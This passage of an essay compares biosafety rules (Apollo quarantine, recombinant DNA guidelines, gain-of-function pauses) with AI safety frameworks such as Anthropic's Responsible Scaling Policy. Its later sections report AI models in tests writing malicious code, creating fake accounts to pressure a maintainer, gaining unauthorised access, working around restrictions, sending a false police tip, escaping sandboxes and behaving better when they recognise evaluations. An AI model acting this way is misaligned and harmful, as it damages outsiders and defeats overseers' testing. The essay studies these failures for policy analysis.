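Restoring the quarantine would have become harder with time. NASA stopped using its regulation on extraterrestrial exposure after Apollo 14, revoked it in 1977 and removed the text from the Code of Federal Regulations in 1991, so sources differ on when the rule ended. Snopes gives the 1991 date and quotes NASA's explanation that the rule had "served its purpose". The eCFR, the online edition of the code, now lists the rule's number as reserved. NASA also moved the lunar samples out of the old laboratory and turned most of the building into offices. In 2021 the White House's *National Strategy for Planetary Protection* set the goal of developing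 a programme for returning material that might contain life, although the United States had run one 50 years earlier and let it lapse.

### What survived in planetary protection

The rules that remained after Apollo mostly protect other worlds from Earth's microbes. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains guidelines that sort missions into five categories. Since 2008 the Moon has been in the second category, which calls for modest precautions. The fifth category is for missions that bring material back to Earth.

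Scientists had a self-interested reason to keep these rules, because bacteria carried from Florida could spoil a search for life on Mars. NASA heated its two Viking landers to kill microbes before launching them in 1975. The life-detection instruments had already spent 54 hours at 120°C. According to NASA's history, the experiments could not use glucose because the heat would have broken it down, although most known organisms can feed on it and Martian ones might have too.

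After Viking found strong oxidising chemicals and no organic compounds on Mars, the Space Science Board advised that landers making a first survey of most of the planet no longer needed heat sterilisation. Ben Clark of Lockheed Martin has explained that this did not apply to missions looking for life. The advice was based on a few square metres of soil at two sites, to a depth of six centimetres, but it was supported by temperature measurements from orbit suggesting that the ground a little deeper was far too cold for any known Earth microbe to grow.

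Some of the evidence later weakened. Viking had heated its soil samples to look for organic compounds, but in 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt that can destroy those compounds when heated. The Curiosity rover has since found organic molecules. COSPAR has also identified "special regions" of Mars where Earth microbes might be able to grow, and requires spacecraft going there to be cleaner. It could tighten the rules for these regions because it had kept a committee and a set of categories to revise. The National Academies compared two reviews of NASA's policy, and both recommend that NASA reassess it frequently.

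One of those reviews also suggested dividing Mars into zones. Some would be reserved for the search for life, while in others NASA would accept the contamination that human explorers inevitably bring, according to Scientific American. Redrawing the zones later wouldn't remove microbes that astronauts had already brought, so NASA would have to survey for life before sending them. The research institute IDA points out that NASA also lacks a legal mandate to make private companies follow its policy.

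### Samples from Mars

The National Academies expect the container of Mars samples to go to a high-security laboratory on Earth, presumably BSL-4, where staff would test the material before releasing any of it. Andy Spry, who advises NASA on planetary protection, also favours a laboratory on Earth. Cowing (2026), in *Mars Sample Return Campaign*, describes a step-by-step procedure for judging whether samples are safe, proposed by a team that NASA and the European Space Agency assembled. It is useful to agree on such a procedure before the samples arrive because nobody yet knows which result will be convenient.

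The American and European campaign may never bring its Mars samples to Earth. Payload's *Mars Sample Return May Be Canceled* considers what would happen if another country fetched the tubes instead. International law would clearly require that country to return the tubes, but it is less clear about the samples inside. In the meantime, that country would have chosen the laboratory for the samples.

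China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and bring at least 500 grams of Martian material to Earth around 2031. Chinese scientists have said that they will follow COSPAR's guidelines and open the samples in a specially built laboratory. But COSPAR cannot enforce its guidelines. Another government could ask for consultations under the Outer Space Treaty, but no foreign agency would have a formal vote on releasing the samples. Goddard's health officials had considerably more power over Apollo, because they could threaten to keep the astronauts out of the country.

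In May 2026 Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, a biologist at McGill University who studies invasive species, proposed examining such samples on the Moon. Robots would do all the handling in automated laboratories, which they call BSL-X units. According to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*, they argue that no laboratory on Earth could guarantee safety, and that the odds of a disaster are "largely unknowable". The Moon is close and isolated and has no apparent life to infect, according to their paper's abstract, reprinted in *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (Cowing, 2026).

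A quarantine laboratory on the Moon would resemble a 1981 design for a five-module quarantine station in Earth orbit, which never flew. The Moon would certainly be a better barrier than the walls of a laboratory in Houston, but a lunar laboratory would be very expensive and would lack the heavy instruments that scientists want to use. Robots also break down, and a crew sent to repair them could carry contamination back to Earth.

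Moxley and Ricciardi would consider letting Martian samples leave a lunar laboratory only after confirming that they were completely sterile. That standard would stop anyone from relaxing the rules too early, but it would also keep the most interesting samples, those that might contain living organisms, on the Moon indefinitely. They also point to bacteria that became resistant to several drugs aboard the International Space Station. This is a real concern, but astronauts already return from the station without quarantine, and a lunar laboratory would not change that.

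### Testing the recombinant DNA hazard

Biologists had an advantage over NASA because they could try to create the organism they feared. In June 1977 about 50 scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA work could turn *E. coli* K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. Many were specialists in infectious disease, a subject few people at Asilomar had known well.

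The participants had results from feeding K-12 to volunteers and from trying to make it dangerous by adding genes that help other strains cause disease. It had not become dangerous. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and K-12 had lost much of its ability to do these things during decades in laboratories. The participants agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not restore that ability.

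Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, reported this conclusion to NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, in a letter that July. Opponents of Senator Kennedy's bill used it effectively, although the full proceedings did not appear until the following year. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, later objected that Gorbach's letter dealt with epidemics and that he said too little in it about other harms. K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a hardier bacterium, or make a hormone or toxin that harmed the person who swallowed it.

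Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at very low doses and leaves antibodies that a blood test can detect. Their team inserted a complete copy of the virus's DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened K-12. They then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.

No mice became infected. The plasmid DNA alone did not infect them either, but the viral DNA did once the researchers cut it free with an enzyme. This showed that the viral genes still worked and that the test could detect infections.

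In a second set of experiments, the researchers put the polyoma DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. When lambda carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, some mice injected with it became infected. A mouse cell can recover a complete viral genome from two joined copies, but cannot easily do so from a single copy joined to other DNA. Even then, lambda carrying the two copies caused infection far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

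Rowe and Martin's team concluded that putting viral DNA into bacteria made it much safer to handle than the natural virus. Critics replied that the experiments had found a route by which the DNA could infect an animal, and that results from one mouse virus, polyoma, could not be assumed to hold for all others. The two sides were partly making different comparisons. The bacteria were much less dangerous than polyoma, but ordinary K-12 bacteria carry no polyoma. The comparison with the virus is useful for a scientist who would otherwise work with it, while the comparison with ordinary K-12 is fairer for someone living near a laboratory that would otherwise have no virus in it.

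The 1976 Guidelines delayed this evidence because they required a P4 laboratory, and the team had to wait for one at Fort Detrick. A local resident then sued to stop the experiment, but early in 1978 a judge refused to block it. The main results appeared in March 1979, almost three years after NIH issued the rules the experiment was meant to test.

### Relaxing the NIH Guidelines

NIH began relaxing the Guidelines before those results were published. A revision in December 1978 exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. Fredrickson could cite the Falmouth meeting, a meeting of virus specialists in England and the discovery in 1977 that many animal genes contain stretches a cell has to cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make the right protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to work in them than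 people had feared at Asilomar.

In January 1980 NIH moved most recombinant DNA experiments in E. coli K-12 to P1, the lowest level of physical containment. A biologist looking for a human gene could now work on an open bench. Three years earlier, the same search had required one of the country's few P4 laboratories. NIH exempted most K-12 work soon afterwards.

NIH had good evidence for this relaxation, especially by 1980, and made it in steps that it could have reversed. The weakest part of the process was who decided, because NIH funded the research and biologists had dominated its advisory committee. But NIH's parent department held a public hearing before approving the 1978 revision, and added outsiders to the committee.

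The biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell then proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee was sympathetic at first but rejected the idea in February 1982. NIH simplified the rules but kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded. Baltimore had a reasonable case, because the hazard that had prompted the Guidelines had mostly gone away. But keeping the rules compulsory preserved the local committees, the reporting duties and the link to grants. When doctors began planning to treat patients by altering their genes, NIH already had a committee that could review the trials in public.

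NIH relaxed that review twice, with very different results. In 1997 it gave up its power to approve each gene therapy trial and left approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though its committee continued to discuss unusual proposals. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked other researchers using the same kind of virus for their records and found that they had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. NIH had loosened its control without most of the evidence its rules required researchers to send. In 2000 it tightened the reporting rules and moved the committee's review to an earlier stage.

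By the time NIH ended its committee's review of gene therapy trials in 2019, researchers had run many more of them, and the FDA had licensed several gene therapies. An outside panel from the Institute of Medicine had also recommended limiting the review to exceptional cases. NIH renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging technologies. The FDA still had to authorise trials, so ending NIH's review removed one of two checks. NIH's draft policy of August 2026, by contrast, would widen the agency's biosafety rules for the first time in decades.

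### Pauses in gain-of-function research

Scientists and officials have found it much harder to settle on rules for gain-of-function research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Supporters said the research would help prevent a pandemic by showing which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but opponents feared that an accident could start one.

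In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. When they ended it, they said they had explained the benefits of the work and given governments time to review their rules, and that scientists should resume only where their governments had settled the conditions. That limit was sensible, but the researchers had no new measurement of the danger, and the people who decided to resume included those who wanted to do the experiments.

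The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents that summer with anthrax, bird flu and smallpox in government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists to pause any such work already under way. NIH later exempted some projects, including research on MERS.

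This time the government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. The firm mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because it had too little data to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. Published estimates of that chance differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two public health researchers who opposed the work, put it at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for each year a laboratory did such research. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

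Much of the gap between the estimates comes from how far each side trusted the barriers. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past infections in high-containment laboratories. Fouchier multiplied together the protection he expected from his own laboratory's equipment, vaccinated staff and other precautions. If those precautions could fail together, this method would greatly understate the danger. But records from other laboratories may overstate the danger in an unusually careful one.

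Officials lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the new departmental review was ready. This was better than letting the pause expire, because the riskiest proposals now faced an extra check. But the Gryphon study had not settled how dangerous the work was, and the department that ran the review also funded the research. The department reviewed only a handful of proposals over the next several years, perhaps because scientists had largely given up such work or because funding officials were referring too little of it.

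In May 2024 the White House issued broader rules that covered more pathogens and were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before they took effect, President Trump signed an executive order in which he demanded a stricter replacement. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The July 2026 policy replaced the suspension with a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

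Evidence for relaxing the ban will be hard to find later, because the ban stops many of the experiments that might supply it. Researchers could run a test like the polyoma one with viruses that do not infect people, and laboratories could record how often staff are exposed to the pathogens they already handle. The results could narrow the enormous gap between Fouchier's estimate and his critics'. But they would not show how far an altered influenza virus would spread among people, because no acceptable experiment could test that.

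## AI safety levels modelled on biosafety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). For each level, Anthropic promised that if a model turned out to have certain dangerous abilities, the company would have certain safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. Unlike a laboratory studying influenza, which can start from a virus that doctors already know, AI developers have to write containment rules for models that nobody has built yet.

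The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Merely possessing a model could be dangerous, because someone might steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the model might escape during internal use. Letting people use it was a separate danger, because some might want help with a weapon. Each level therefore had two lists of safeguards, one for each danger.

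| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for the weights | Safeguards for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training the model to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting problems |
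| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low-level ability to act on its own | Security that would probably stop most criminals and make theft expensive even for a state | Automated detection of misuse; experts try to defeat the safeguards before release |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. When it announced the policy, Anthropic presented the pause as an incentive to solve safety problems, since staff would have to solve them before training a more powerful model.

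In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would measure danger against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI. It therefore could not excuse a model that could cause a catastrophe by pointing out that a rival's model could too.

### The first revisions and ASL-3

After a year, Anthropic found that it had not followed every rule. Its online revision log lists one set of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had made staff rush.

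The same revision replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that good tests changed too quickly to specify in advance. That reason is sensible, but the change has the same drawback as WHO's move from fixed levels to risk assessments, because an outsider can check a test score more easily than an argument.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because dangerous abilities do not naturally come in neat levels. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had activated that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the 2023 promise would have required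 a definition of ASL-4 by then. Anthropic answered that its policy contained ability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had also promised.

About a week before that release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier versions had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This is a fair point about numbers, but one insider may be enough to cause serious harm, since the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a single researcher inside an Army laboratory.

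The most important ASL-3 barrier against misuse is a set of classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's responses and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also planned to control who gets access, monitor use afterwards with slower and more detailed checks, and respond rapidly when someone finds a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards).

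These layers only protect the routes where they are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was less serious than turning the classifiers off for everyone. But it was more like the open hatch in the Pacific than a torn glove, because the barrier was missing from a whole route.

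### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

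Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to measure the risk more directly, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

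Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report that judged it currently impossible to defend against the most capable states' top-priority operations. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

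These may be good reasons for a company to change its policy, but none of them is evidence that the hazard had shrunk. NIH had such evidence when it relaxed its Guidelines. The company also made the decision internally. The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

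PC Gamer treats the promise to pause as gone, which is slightly too strong. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.
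- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The policy now also allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic refused to make this argument in 2023, and its board and the Trust must explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on it.

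Some parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months that describes any noteworthy departures from its safeguards. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers the most capable models and the public version leaves out important information. In April the Trust gained the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also publishes a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

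The safety levels now have a much smaller role. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections, but it considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Developers would instead have to make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic had never activated a level above ASL-3 when it stopped using the biosafety pattern to plan ahead.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises other people had relied on, making future promises harder to trust. On the day version 3.0 came out, an Anthropic employee had already argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Both are largely right. The escape clause existed, but a reader of the 2023 announcement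 would have come away remembering the pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, while worrying that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later made a broader promise. On the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026, he said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety and human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Version 3.4 contains no such unconditional commitment.

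### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Both companies use if-then thresholds, but neither organises its safeguards into numbered levels like those used in biosafety.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these dangers needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate "Critical Capability Levels" for each danger, including harmful manipulation. Separate thresholds avoid one weakness of Anthropic's original scheme, which gave a single number to a model that might be dangerous in biology and harmless in other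 ways.

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But poor test results can still delay a product. OpenAI withheld a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

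### How a model differs from a pathogen

A microbiologist choosing a biosafety level usually knows what the agent is and what it has done to people. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it lacked this advantage, and compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Staff can test a model only after training it, and a better prompt or a little extra training may later bring out abilities that the first tests missed. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for this by treating a model as having an ability if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training could produce it.

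Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult the measurement can be. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and their efficiency each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is a speed-up in progress by a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at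 both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not reached the threshold by then.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner notes that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's progress. Forecasting lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. This is useful because the company admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders have not seen enough of the forecasts to check them.

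A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen microbe. A thief with a few bacteria needs a laboratory and some skill to grow more, while someone who copies a model's weights has the entire model and needs only suitable computers to run it. The thief would not have to run Anthropic's classifiers either. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, like weakening a bacterium, provides protection that remains after a theft. But the thief could train the refusals away, much as someone could remove a mirror bacterium's dependence on an artificial nutrient.

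The comparison with biosafety levels is weakest once Anthropic sells a model to the public. A BSL-3 laboratory is meant to keep tuberculosis bacteria inside, while Anthropic earns more when more people use its models, so its safeguards have to allow almost every request and block the few dangerous ones. Anthropic's 2023 announcement also compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, which fits this case better.

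Finally, bacteria grow in the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model would attack outsiders' computers in some real situations. A test catches 80% of such models and passes every safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

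Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well. The test catches only 40% of them, and the chance after a pass is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation the possibility that the company's models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

Defenders of thresholds can accept all these differences and still argue that thresholds make a developer prepare. Good classifiers take a long time to build, so a company that waits until a model is dangerous will not have them ready. Anthropic described ASL-3 about 20 months before activating it. The company says the requirement pushed it to develop its classifiers, and that the cost was reasonable.

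This argument is strong for ASL-3 but much weaker for ASL-4, where Anthropic could not say in advance what the safeguards should be. Preparation also depended partly on the threat of a pause, because a team that was late with a safeguard would delay a valuable product. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic may be able to release the product anyway if competitors are close behind.

### Test environments in 2026

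Testers may have to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse in order to find out whether it can break into computers. Fort Detrick could test its barriers with a harmless bacterium, but testing a harmless model would reveal little about a dangerous one. Keeping the model away from real people and systems then depends largely on the test environment.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

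The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. But when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Testing only whether a model can recognise harm would therefore have missed the problem.

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents during an external partner's cybersecurity tests, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

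In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so safeguards that apply only above a high threshold of ability could miss this kind of breach. Anthropic might take even longer to notice an action that left fewer traces than a message to the police.

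Anthropic initially put much of the blame on how the tests were set up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins to a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. According to its October report, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping in most of the cases, so the set-up is an incomplete explanation.

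Multiplying together the chances that each barrier fails understates the danger in a laboratory if the failures share a cause. This calculation could be even more misleading for an AI model that tries one route after another, because such a model can find the weakest point in a set of barriers, while a microbe does not search for a way out.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. By mid-November it had given six outside researchers the same access to its systems and safety practices that employees have. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

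Part of that improvement may come from models recognising the tests. When the UK institute replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less but also stated more often that they were being tested. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate evaluation in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The model might have behaved just as well without that suspicion. Cutting off the internet during testing protects strangers from accidents, but it could make it harder to find out whether suspicion affects behaviour, because the test becomes less like the online work that customers will give the model.

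## Research pauses and scientists' agreements as models for AI

AI Safety Levels let a developer continue working under stronger safeguards, whereas the 1974 moratorium stopped some experiments altogether. People who worry about AI have long wondered whether their field could do the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was early to study this precedent. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) set out to check the familiar story that scientists spotted a danger in advance and dealt with it. She drew on published sources and four interviews. She spoke to Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the meeting, and to the Harvard geneticist George Church. She also interviewed Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, who explained why efforts to prepare for AI looked unpromising to him.

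### What Grace found

The dangers that prompted the meeting turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. The meeting did improve ordinary laboratory safety, which mattered because rapid progress had attracted researchers who had never learned to handle microbes. It also plausibly averted regulation, though Grace did not try to determine whether that was good for society. When MIRI released the report, it noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions. The more favorable conclusions deserve some caution because two of the four interviewees were describing their own meeting.

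Grace also compared Asilomar with AI safety work in 2015. Both dealt with new risks that were hard to reason about, where a mistake might be too damaging to learn from. But in 1974 leading scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves, while AI researchers in 2015 rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already do, while most people preparing for AI expected the danger to be at least 15 years away.

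Both differences have since shrunk, so in these respects Asilomar is a better precedent for AI now than when Grace studied it. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a July 2026 letter about slowing AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026).

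### Six attempts

| Attempt | Addressed to | Request | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | AI researchers and developers | Follow 23 broad principles | No limit |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Spirit of Asilomar, February 2025 | Mostly governments, funders and other scientists | 27 separate entreaties about biotechnology | No common period |
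| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody by name | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | Support international work on tools for slowing AI development | No slowdown requested yet |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Congress | Keep a much stronger new model from helping to build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each model |

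The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held its 2017 meeting at the same conference centre the biologists had used. Attendees voted on principles for AI, and each principle needed the support of at least 90% of those voting. One principle called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another called for strict controls on AI that improves itself. Well over a thousand AI researchers signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. They had little visible effect on what companies built. The signatories had not agreed to stop any particular work, so a company could develop AI as fast as it liked without clearly breaking its word. A 90% threshold also favours principles that require almost no one to change their plans.

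The same institute's 2023 letter was much more definite. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the text, they argued that developers should build powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

Elon Musk signed the letter, according to the blog reallyducksoup (2025). The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company that July.

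Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that if tests found dangerous abilities in a model, its developer and other developers doing similar work would pause. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts can agree on this more easily before they have to decide which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous".

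AI's use in biotechnology was one of five themes at the biologists' anniversary meeting in February 2025, but the participants did not try to arrange a pause in AI development. The meeting's entreaties were not binding, so a developer could ignore them as easily as the 2017 principles.

The October 2025 statement asked for far more than the biologists had in 1974. Its organisers reported that 64% of people polled agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. No government adopted the prohibition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

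The employees' letter of July 2026 was more cautious. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories as wanting tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. In the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they explain that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

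Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, and Musk replied "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Two days later, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month, but there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

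### How much time a waiting period buys

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.

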